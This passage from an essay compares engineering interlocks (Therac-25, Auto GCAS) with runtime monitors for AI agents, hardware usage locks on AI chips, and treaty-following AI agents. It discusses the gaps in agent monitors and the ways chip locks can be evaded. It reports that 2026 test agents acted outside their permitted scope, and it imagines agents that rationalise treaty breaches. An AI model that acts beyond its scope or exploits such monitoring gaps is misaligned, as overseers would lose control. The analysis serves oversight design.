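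AECL had reused some of the older software, and related errors later turned up in the Therac-20. They had injured nobody there because the hardware interlocks stopped the machine before it could do harm. Comparing the two machines gives a rough test of the interlocks' effect, although the machines also differed in other ways.

The company's confidence also delayed the repair. After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, AECL told the hospital that the machine could not have overdosed the patient and suggested an electrical fault. The hospital found no such fault and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later another patient received an overdose.

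Leveson and Turner warn against naming a single cause for accidents like these, and poor testing and slow reporting clearly contributed. But when one program both runs a machine and checks its safety, a single error can cause the danger and disable the check. A better program reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Three decades later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

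### Run-time assurance

Aerospace engineers have a general method for keeping the check separate from the controller, called run-time assurance. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it, a primary controller, which may be a human pilot, an autopilot or a neural network, proposes a command, and a monitor predicts whether the command would breach a safety limit. If it would, a backup controller replaces or modifies the command until the danger is over. Otherwise, the command passes through unchanged.

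The monitor and the backup can be fairly simple because they only have to keep the aircraft safe, not complete its mission. Engineers can therefore check them far more thoroughly than the primary controller, and don't have to repeat those checks each time someone updates the primary controller. This is attractive for systems that nobody can fully test. For example, rules for commercial aviation require some failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to fly that many hours.

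The guarantee depends on the monitor's model of the aircraft. If the real aircraft turns more slowly than the model predicts, the backup may take over too late. Hobbs and colleagues also say that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

#### When to take over

A vehicle can be within a safety limit but no longer able to avoid breaking it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, so it is in what they call the constraint set, the states that currently satisfy the limit. But it is outside the safe set, the states from which a controller can keep satisfying the limit from then on. The monitor has to keep the car inside the safe set.

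The backup should therefore act when the remaining margin equals what recovery will use up. For a car, that is the stopping distance, *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* is the braking rate. At 100 miles per hour (147 feet per second), with braking of 25 feet per second per second, the car needs about 430 feet. Braking at 600 feet would take control from a driver who may have been about to brake anyway, while waiting until 300 feet would be too late to avoid hitting the wall. In practice, engineers add some distance for the delay before the brakes take effect and for sensor errors.

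### Aircraft that pull up by themselves

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies this rule to fighter jets and has been in F-16s since autumn 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up.

The height that a recovery uses up depends heavily on the dive. Suppose an aircraft is flying at a speed *v* of 800 feet per second, takes a time *t* of one second to roll level, and then pulls up with a force *n* of five times its weight. If *γ* is the angle of the dive and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, the height lost is roughly

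*vt* sin *γ* + *v*²(1 − cos *γ*) / ((*n* − 1)*g*).

The first term is the height lost during the roll, and the second is the height lost in the pull-up. The table gives the results over flat ground, without a safety buffer.

| Angle of dive | Height needed to recover |
|---|---|
| 10° | 210 feet |
| 30° | 1,070 feet |
| 45° | 2,020 feet |
| 60° | 3,180 feet |

A trigger set at a fixed height would work badly. At 3,180 feet it would save the pilot in the steepest of these dives, but it would also take control from every pilot flying below that height on purpose. A trigger low enough to avoid this would act too late in a steep dive. Comparing the margin with the height needed to recover solves both problems, as long as the map and the model of the aircraft are accurate.

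#### A save over Arizona

Hobbs and colleagues describe one of the system's early successes. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned him about his altitude, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

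The warnings failed because they needed a conscious pilot. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) notes that ground-proximity warnings in general have prevented many accidents but still rely on the crew to respond. Even an alert pilot would have had little time. The aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second, so it would have dropped at least 1,800 feet if the pilot had hesitated for two seconds.

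By the early 2020s, US officials had credited Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. This count is much better evidence of lives saved than the number of starts that ignition interlocks have blocked, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive near the ground will almost certainly die unless something else flies the aircraft.

#### Staying out of the pilot's way

The designers of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system for fighter aircraft, set three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Fighter pilots train to fly low and fast, and an unwanted pull-up during an attack run could spoil the mission or put the aircraft in another one's path. Pilots who don't trust the system will also want to switch it off, as machine operators do with a guard that gets in their way. A system that misses a few crashes but stays on may therefore save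 more lives than a stricter one that pilots disable.

*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* turns the second requirement into two conditions. The recovery must use the strongest command that the flight controls allow, and the aircraft's lowest point must just touch the edge of a buffer zone above the ground. A gentler pull-up would use more height, so it would have to start earlier, when the pilot might still be in control of the situation. Waiting and then pulling up hard minimizes false triggers, but it leaves only the buffer to absorb an error in the map. The pilot can also override the system, in case it is wrong and the pilot is awake to notice.

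The sudden change of control can itself be disruptive. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a paper on the VISTA F-16 research jet, describes growing interest in filters that work more gradually. Such a filter calculates the safe command closest to the one the pilot gave, instead of handing the aircraft to a preset manoeuvre. If a pilot turned towards a hill, the filter would make the turn shallower but leave the pilot some control.

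Auto GCAS reverses the arrangement people usually imagine for AI. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the human is the complex controller whose workings nobody can inspect, while the monitor is transparent and uses no machine learning. The same monitor could supervise a neural network flying the aircraft, because it needs only the aircraft's position and speed and the location of the ground, not information about how the network makes its decisions.

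### Checking an AI agent's actions

Software engineers have built a similar layer for AI agents. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language for writing rules that a program checks while the agent works. Each rule specifies a trigger (such as a bank transfer the agent is about to make), a condition to check, and the response if the condition holds.

The program can respond in four general ways: stop the action, ask the user to approve it, carry out another action that the rule specifies, or have a language model re-examine the plan. Because the check comes between the agent's decision and its execution, a blocked command never runs. Wang and colleagues contrast this with earlier tools such as ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate the possible effects of an agent's actions but can't prevent them.

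The researchers tested the rules on agents that run computer code, on household robots and on self-driving cars. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules, to see whether people could avoid writing them all by hand.

| Type of agent | Main results | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code-running agents | Prevented over 90% of unsafe executions | Identified 87% of risky code |
| Household robots | Eliminated all hazardous actions | Caught 71% of hazards; 96% of alarms were correct |
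| Self-driving cars | Full compliance with traffic law | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

The checks added only milliseconds, so speed is not a reason to omit them. The results are good for such a simple method, but they come from collections of hazards that researchers had already identified, such as fires, electric shocks and 25 types of software vulnerability. A rule can do well on these and still miss a danger that nobody has thought of. The rules that o1 wrote for household robots rarely raised a false alarm, but they missed more than a quarter of the hazards.

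A 90 percent success rate also offers less protection when an agent makes many attempts. If each unsafe action independently had a one in ten chance of getting through, at least one of ten such actions would get through about 65 percent of the time. But real failures are unlikely to be independent. If no rule covers a kind of action, the agent can repeat it any number of times without setting off the check.

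### Why authority is harder to sense than height

Some limits on AI agents are easy to measure, such as a maximum payment or a ban on deleting files. Often, though, people care most about a broader limit, which is that the agent should not exceed its authority. Authority is harder to measure than an aircraft's height above the ground, which instruments and a map can supply regardless of who owns the aircraft. An agent's authority depends on what the user asked for and meant, and on who was entitled to give permission, and much of this may not be written down.

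Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. If Bob is the user's son, who regularly gets money, the agent should send it without asking. But the user may also have a new colleague called Bob, and the agent could then send the money to the wrong person. Their rule requires the user to confirm any transfer to someone who is not a verified family member.

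The rule checks whether the recipient is on a list as a proxy for whether the user permits the payment. Like the alcohol measured in one breath, this proxy produces both kinds of error. If the user wants to pay a plumber who is not on the list, the confirmation request is a false trigger. If the agent sends the son $5,000 instead of $100, the rule lets the payment through because it checks only the recipient. The user could add a limit on the amount, but that will cause a false trigger in a month when the son's rent is due and the larger sum is correct.

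Permission also varies between organisations. Wang and colleagues note that a hospital may consider it unsafe for an agent to adjust a drug dose by itself, while a research laboratory may allow this to speed up its experiments, even though a sensor would detect the same action in both places. Unlike F-16s, which can all use the same laws of physics, organisations each have to write their own rules for agents and update them as people change jobs and projects.

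Sometimes only a combination of steps is forbidden. An office agent may have permission to read customer records and to send emails, but not to email the records to a stranger. A monitor that checked each action alone would approve both steps. AgentSpec is intended to judge the next action together with everything the agent has done so far, which would in principle catch this, but someone still has to foresee the combination and write a rule for it.

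#### The margin and the backup

It is also unclear what the remaining margin would be for an agent. The point where a pilot must pull up probably corresponds most closely to the last step before something irreversible. The user can correct a draft email but can't recall one that a customer has read. A monitor can therefore let an agent work freely on drafts and copies, but ask for approval before the agent makes payments, deletes files or contacts outsiders. This is cruder than the rule for aircraft, because nobody can calculate how much harm a message will do, but it puts the checks before actions where intervening later would be useless.

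Stopping is a good backup for most office tasks, but not all. An agent that halts halfway through moving a company's database may leave orders missing from both the old system and the new one. Auto GCAS can use much the same recovery over any terrain, while agents may need a different recovery for each kind of task.

#### Judgement or narrow permissions

A language model could judge whether an action fits the user's wishes, and AgentSpec allows this as one of its responses. The model can consider context that a list leaves out, such as an email in which the user mentioned the plumber. But a model that has misunderstood an instruction may repeat the mistake when it checks its own plan. The Therac-25 had a similar weakness, because its software both operated the machine and did much of the checking. Using a different model as the judge should help, though two models trained on similar text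 may make similar mistakes. Either kind of judge would be harder to verify than the monitor in Auto GCAS.

Limiting what the agent can reach is more reliable. A user can give it a payment card with a $200 limit, or access to one folder instead of the whole disk. The bank or the operating system then enforces the limit without having to work out what anyone intended. The agent may still spend the $200 badly, but the limit restricts how much damage it can do.

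Narrow permissions have a drawback that German factory inspectors would recognise. An agent that needs a second folder has to stop and ask, and a user who has answered 20 such requests in a morning may give it access to the whole disk. If the requests are nearly always harmless, the user will also stop reading them and approve them out of habit. A design that followed ISO 14119 would make the safe way convenient, for example with a permission that covers one extra folder for one task and then expires. This would probably improve safety more than a stricter rule that people learn to switch off.

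#### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that agents under test had acted outside their permitted scope despite technical restrictions. The incidents led to the company pauses that summer and autumn, and they are strong evidence that the restrictions around some of the most capable agents had gaps. They happened at companies that know these systems better than almost any of their customers do.

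These cases don't show how often such restrictions fail, because that would require counting the comparable runs in which the agents stayed within scope. They also didn't test AgentSpec, and a layer that checked every action might have stopped some of them. But the tests of AgentSpec measured how well rules handle known hazards, and a capable agent with many tools can act in ways its developers did not anticipate. High scores on those tests are therefore a poor guide to how well the same rules would contain such an agent.

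A better set of rules would still leave control with whoever runs the agent. AgentSpec lets users write their own rules, which is sensible for someone who wants protection from an agent's mistakes. But it gives no assurance to anyone else, because a company can delete a rule it finds inconvenient. This is one reason some engineers want to build limits into the chips on which AI systems run.

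## Usage locks built into AI chips

A lock built into another firm's chip is much harder for a company to remove than a rule in its own software. Engineers have proposed several such locks since 2024. The simplest is a meter that stops the chip when a licence runs out, and the most ambitious is a sealed processor that enforces rules agreed between rival governments.

These proposals focus on chips because advanced AI needs them in large numbers and few firms can make them. Anyone can easily copy a dataset or a training method, but a developer training a leading model needs tens of thousands of specialised chips. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares computing power to uranium, which inspectors track to find out who might be building a bomb. It adds that the comparison is imperfect, because inspectors can measure uranium enrichment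 but a computation leaves no physical trace. A chip just used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to forecast the weather. This is a good reason to put the check inside the chip, where it can work while the computation is running.

### Offline licensing

In January 2024, a report from the Center for a New American Security and another from RAND proposed that AI chips should work only with an up-to-date digital licence, an idea called offline licensing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) turned this idea into a simple design that a manufacturer might add to existing chips.

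1. The chip's owner sends a regulator the chip's identity number and any other information that the regulator requires, such as where the chip is and what it is for.
2. If the regulator approves, it issues a small file that names the chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret key, and the chip can check the signature but can't forge it.
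3. When the chip starts, its firmware (the built-in code that controls the hardware) checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence is for this chip and that its serial number is higher than any used before.
4. The firmware records the serial number in memory that the owner can't alter, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the cycles to the chip's allowance.
5. The firmware deducts cycles as the chip works. At zero the chip halts until it has another valid licence.

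The owner can deliver the licence on a memory stick, so the chip needs no internet connection. Letting a licence lapse is also more reliable than sending a command to stop, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*).

#### How many licences a large model needs

Suppose that a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and that a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed. In 30 days the chip performs

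10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^21 operations.

A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 96,000 monthly licences. The developer could run 96,000 chips for one month or 32,000 for three. Either way, the application to the regulator would be so large that the developer would find it hard to disguise the run as a small research project.

But Petrie's licence counts cycles, so it measures how long a chip runs rather than how much it computes. His sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. A developer who raised the chips' computing speed from 40 to 50 percent of the maximum would need a fifth fewer monthly licences for the same model, or about 77,000. The count also doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

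The length of a licence determines how quickly a regulator can stop a training run. A developer with 96,000 chips and fresh monthly licences could finish the whole run before any of them expired. With weekly licences, the regulator could stop the run less than a quarter of the way through. But each chip has to record every used licence permanently, and Petrie thinks it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of suitable memory. With 100 bits and one used per licence, a chip could accept monthly licences for about eight years, or weekly ones for less than two.

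#### How soon it could work

Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and could deploy it within a year. The chip would need to reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed and prevent a return to older versions. Nvidia's documents suggest that its H100 chip, which many AI developers have used, does both. Petrie made these estimates from outside the company, without the chip's full design. A more secure version built into the hardware would take two to four years.

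Petrie thought licensing would probably be simpler to implement than the limits Nvidia put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, because a licence doesn't have to distinguish one kind of computation from another. But Nvidia soon released a driver that mistakenly removed the limit on one of its cards, and Petrie warned of a similar danger with licensing. If the manufacturer ever signs flawed firmware, owners who haven't installed a later version can exploit the flaw indefinitely.

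### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Offline licensing can turn a chip on or off, but it can't detect what the chip is doing. In work commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and colleagues propose adding a device that can, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG).

The device consists of a small "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip and a sealed casing around both. The processor can read the data and instructions that pass in and out of the chip. If sensors detect someone breaking in, the device wipes its secret keys, and it can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. The designers keep the fuse mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

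Petrie and Aarne's preferred version, described in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), puts the processor on the only route data can take to the AI chip. They call this part an "Interlock", and it can hold data back as well as read it.

Each guarantee processor issues a signed receipt for the operations its chip contributed to a training run. The processors pass on these receipts with the intermediate results and add them up to measure the size of the run. The developer can then prove that training a model took fewer than, for example, 10^26 operations without revealing the exact number or how the training worked. Such a limit on total operations is much closer to what a regulator wants to know than a count of cycles.

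The owner, a regulator or a group of governments can set the device up to produce proofs and leave any punishment to those who check them. They can also have it enforce a rule, for example by halting a training run until the model has passed certain tests. An owner can even put its own chips under a rule that it can't lift for a fixed period, which Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment. This resembles the Philippine savings account that stayed locked until a chosen date, except that rivals can verify the lock. Two companies that each feared the other would break a pause could both commit their chips to it for six months and renew well before the term ended, so that if either planned to stop, its failure to renew would warn the other.

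Guarantee processors are still limited in what they can measure. A program that searches for weaknesses in a computer network does the same computation whether its user means to repair them or to break in. Petrie and colleagues accept that the chip can't detect intent, and that nobody can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a chip to check. Proposals to have AI agents carry out treaty rules are attempts to supply some of the judgement that the chip lacks.

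#### What exists and what is missing

Some of the technology needed for usage locks is already on sale. Many AI chips can encrypt their data and prove to an outsider which code they are running. Makers of cryptographic equipment have used casings that respond to tampering for decades. But according to Petrie and Aarne, only four devices held the top rating under the main American standard for such equipment in April 2025, and these were built to protect cryptographic keys. A leading AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its casing would have to let the heat out without letting an intruder in.

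Engineers would also have to build a guarantee processor that rival governments could inspect and trust, and software that can work out what thousands of chips computed together. Petrie and Aarne suggest a research programme costing between $10 million and $100 million. They think deployment could follow in two to four years if the parts fit easily into existing equipment.

Deployment would take longer if chip designers had to build the device in. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change the designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in leading AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, which would be possible only under the shortest of these estimates.

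### Checking where a chip is

The US Congress has taken up a weaker measure, a check that reports a chip's location but does not disable it. The immediate aim is to curb smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Financial Times investigation cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Smugglers often use a shell company to import the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and send them on to China.

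One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal. A trusted server at a known place sends the signal, and the chip answers with a signed proof of its identity. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the answer after four milliseconds, the chip can be at most 600 kilometres away, because light travels 1,200 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, where vendors have openly sold restricted chips. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer without copying its secret identity to another machine.

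If a chip fails this check, the exporter and the government learn that something may be wrong. They can question the buyer or refuse further sales, but the missing chip still works. A location lock would restrict the chip itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose chips that shut down or limit themselves when they enter an unauthorised area. They expect this to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers can deliver, but don't claim it would be perfectly secure.

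#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips. Later drafts were looser. A July draft in the House counted regular audits at the buyer's site as a "chip security mechanism". A late August amendment extended the deadline to a year and called for technology that was "feasible and appropriate" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

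The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Reports differ on what the bill required. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a press release from the House's China committee, describes a requirement for location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the bill did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and that some existing security practices would count toward compliance. Both could be roughly right if companies had to verify where their chips were but could choose how.

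The bill provides only that it may not be read as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A company could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could require one. Supporters sometimes overstate this provision. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes it but claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. According to the China committee's release, the bill also directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards.

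By November 2026 the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, though the White House had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), a campaigner for AI controls saw "as much as a 65% chance" that at least a couple of three bills, the act and two related ones, would pass.

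Their prospects improved on 3 December, when the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include all three in the final defence package, according to people Eastland quotes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century. Eastland reports that the act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

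### Nvidia, China and "kill switches"

In late July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20, a less powerful chip it had designed for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator claimed that American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely.

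Nvidia answered within a week, in English and Chinese. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, denied that Nvidia's chips contain any of these things and argued that they never should. He called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption device that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence made people trust the technology less. Reber compared a kill switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

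Some of Reber's criticism doesn't apply to the proposals made since 2024. He objected to secret backdoors, but offline licensing would be public, and Petrie and colleagues want anyone to be able to inspect the flexHEG design. His objection to a single point of failure is much stronger. A licence would also give the dealer in his comparison more power than a remote brake would, because the car would stop whenever the dealer failed to renew the licence.

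A location check is less dangerous but may still carry some risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a mandatory check could weaken a chip's security. Supporters can reply that modern chips can already prove their identity, so the check mostly uses an existing feature for a new purpose. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that existing security components would attract more attacks once governments relied on them, and that a successful attack could do more harm.

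Nvidia has since moved some way towards tracking. An industry group it belonged to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But at the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for US government audits. In 2025 Reber had defended "optional software features, controlled by the user". Fleet Intelligence is in line with his preference for software over hardware, but these customers can no longer decline it.

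#### Buyers who go elsewhere

The Chinese complaint came while Congress was still debating the bill, so the possibility of a lock may alone be enough to deter foreign buyers. A buyer can't easily prove that a chip has no hidden switch, just as a rival government can't easily prove that a weapon has a working lock. Buyers who worry about this have a reason to buy from someone else, so the approach depends on there being few other sellers.

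Petrie replies that a lock could increase sales, because governments might allow exports of locked chips to customers who could otherwise buy none. That is plausible for a data centre in the Gulf or South-East Asia, if the alternative is a much slower chip. The argument is weaker for China, whose government wants its own chip industry and has reason to distrust any switch controlled from Washington. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026.

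Petrie and Aarne guess that an extra cost of 1 or 2 percent would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, and perhaps 20 percent if senior leaders strongly supported the scheme.

### Tampering, old chips and cheaper training

A chip lock might have to withstand a government with its own laboratories, rather than a driver with a few tools, as a breath-test interlock does. Petrie and Aarne think that states could probably defeat the best casings available today, at a cost per chip that is hard to estimate. That cost is the main defence against large-scale cheating, because a leading training run needs tens of thousands of chips. Opening even one casing might take weeks of careful work, and random inspections may catch the attempt. The defence is much weaker for a finished model, since a thief may need to compromise only one device to copy it.

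Locks are harder to add to chips that have already been sold. A manufacturer can offer new firmware with a licence check, but an owner can keep the old version. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips. This would work on a cloud company that plans to keep buying, but hardly at all on a smuggler. Old chips become less important as faster ones replace them, but they still work, so a government could keep a register of large collections of unlocked chips.

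Better training methods would also weaken a fixed limit. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, the model in the earlier example would need about 12,000 monthly licences after three years instead of 96,000. The regulator could lower its threshold, but it would then have to examine many more users, most of them harmless. Developers might also build a system from several smaller models, each under the limit, although Petrie and colleagues expect this to reduce performance somewhat. They conclude that controls on chips can govern only the most demanding AI work at any given time. A lock might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by some years, which would be useful if other defences improved in the meantime.

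### Who should hold the key

If one regulator signs every licence, anyone who steals its key can license any chip. The regulator, or a government that controls it, can also stop every chip by refusing to renew licences. It might refuse a foreign company's renewals during a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. An outage could also stop chips, much as a cyberattack on an ignition interlock supplier in 2026 left sober drivers unable to start their cars. Owners could keep spare licences for an outage, but these would also let them run their chips for longer after a deliberate refusal.

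Petrie proposes sharing the power by requiring several regulators to sign. The table shows the consequences if three governments each hold a key.

| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal to forge a licence | Refusals needed to stop a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 1 | 3 |
| Any two of three | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 |

If a licence needs *k* signatures out of *n*, a thief needs *k* keys to forge one, and the chip stops only if at least *n* − *k* + 1 signatories refuse to sign. No choice of *k* protects fully against both improper licensing and improper shutdowns. If one signature is enough, each government can license its own chips indefinitely, so the lock binds none of them. If all must sign, any one of them can shut down the others' data centres. Requiring two signatures out of three is a reasonable compromise unless two of the governments ally against the third.

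Petrie and colleagues propose a "baseline ruleset", a set of uses that stay available after a licence expires, to soften the effect of a refusal to renew it. They compare it to a bill of rights. The ruleset might allow small groups of chips to do anything, or larger groups to run particular models that the key holders have already approved. A hospital could then keep using its diagnostic model during a dispute. But nobody can reliably force owners to update these permanent rights, so any mistake in them would also be permanent.

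#### Locks between rivals

If the United States held the key to locks on exported chips, the locks would restrict foreign buyers but not the United States, much as American codes once restricted the West German air force. That may be enough to enforce export controls. An agreement between the United States and China would need locks on both countries' chips that neither country could open alone.

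Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Each side could also make the casings for the other's chips, since it would want them to be strong. Inspectors from both sides would watch the factories and take apart finished devices chosen at random. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, testing one device in every 1,000 would give inspectors a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Testing three in every 1,000 would raise this to about 95 percent. If only ten devices had been compromised, even the higher rate would give a 3 percent chance.

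A country that can make its own chips could still leave the agreement by building new ones without the lock. Petrie and colleagues think it would usually have little reason to do so if others would notice quickly. In their model, an agreement holds if a country that broke it would have at most a 75 percent chance of winning the resulting race, the race would carry at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and winning would be worth at most about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement.

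By a rough calculation from these numbers, if defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, breaking the agreement is worth about 1.01 times as much as keeping it (0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5), so the two choices are almost equal. The result depends heavily on what leaders think victory would bring. A government that valued victory at three times the agreement would expect to double its payoff by cheating, and the locks would then protect the agreement only until that government had built a secret supply of chips.

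## AI agents that refuse to break treaties, and automatic penalties for a first strike

A lock in a chip can count computations, but it can't detect what they are for. An AI agent might be able to tell, because it can compare its instructions with a rule. Governments could therefore sign a treaty on what their agents may not do, and build agents that refuse orders to break it. A more drastic idea is for a state to set up a mechanism that locks or destroys some of its own most valuable assets if the state attacks first.

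### Agents that put a treaty above an order

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposed that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, Institute for Law and AI, 2025) extends this to relations between states. Each government that joined a treaty would build its agents to obey instructions except where doing so would breach the treaty. Such a treaty might ban attacks on power grids or limit how far agents are used to automate AI research.

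Maas and Olasunkanmi worry about what they call "henchmen", agents that are loyal to a government and indifferent to the law. A human official may refuse an illegal order, tell a journalist about it or fear arrest abroad, but these checks don't apply to a henchman. In experiments they cite, machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. A henchman might also break a treaty without orders if it judged that doing so would help its government. Other states could not tell whether anyone had ordered the breach and might assume that the government had. *Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier essay, argues that others will be very reluctant to sign an agreement with a party that can't show its agents will comply.

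Maas and Olasunkanmi sketch how an agent could check itself before it accepts a goal or takes a step.

1. The agent looks for ways in which the goal or step might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works out the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other sources, such as a tribunal's rulings, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the act is to be a breach and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty allows.
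5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest another way to do the job.

Suppose a treaty forbids attacks on power grids and allows agents to take actions with at most a 5 percent risk of breaching it. A government tells its agent to map the network of a foreign grid operator. The agent could read the operator's public documents. If it estimated a 20 percent chance that logging in with a stolen password counts as an attack, it would refuse to log in.

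An AI agent that refuses to break treaties works like an ignition interlock, but it relies on a legal judgment instead of a sensor reading. It would trigger falsely if it refused a lawful order, and it would miss a violation if it reasoned its way to a convenient reading of the treaty. A full legal analysis before every action would also take too much computing power. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents reuse earlier answers and analyse only doubtful cases in depth, much as people see a lawyer only when they are unsure.

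AI systems are already fairly good at this kind of legal work. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading international law competition for students, and the judges gave them average to superior marks, a few nearly perfect. But the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. More worryingly, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that the chatbots they tested could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but had relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit groups. An agent's written reasoning may therefore not show how it reached its answer.

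Newer models are probably better at legal analysis, but the same skill also makes it easier to find excuses for breaking a treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that a very capable agent could justify a breach so well that human supervisors would miss the flaw in its argument. They consider today's agents too "brittle, unreliable" for the scheme, which they intend for later systems.

### Who interprets the treaty

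The agent would interpret the treaty first, perhaps thousands of times a day. By default it would follow the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under its rules, an interpreter gives words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and considers how the parties have applied the treaty since. If the meaning is still unclear, the interpreter can consult the negotiation records.

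Evidence of how states have applied a treaty is easy to fake online. Maas and Olasunkanmi give the example of the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least 33 percent of the time. A government could flood the internet with invented accounts of state practice in the same way. Agents could avoid much of this false evidence by consulting only an authenticated record that all the treaty's parties had approved.

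Even if AI agents refused to break treaties, governments would still honestly disagree about what a treaty requires. Government lawyers normally prefer a defensible reading that favours their own side, and governments would probably want their agents to do the same. Each side's agents could then follow the treaty as they read it while the other side saw repeated breaches.

The parties could instead write their own rules of interpretation and set up a tribunal. Its judges could rule on hypothetical cases before any agent faced a real one, and every agent would follow the same rulings. This seems the better choice, because people whom both sides have accepted would make the final decisions. But it also gives the tribunal control over the restrictions, since a new ruling would change what every agent refuses to do. A state that thought the judges had departed from the original agreement might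 leave the treaty.

### Who answers for a breach

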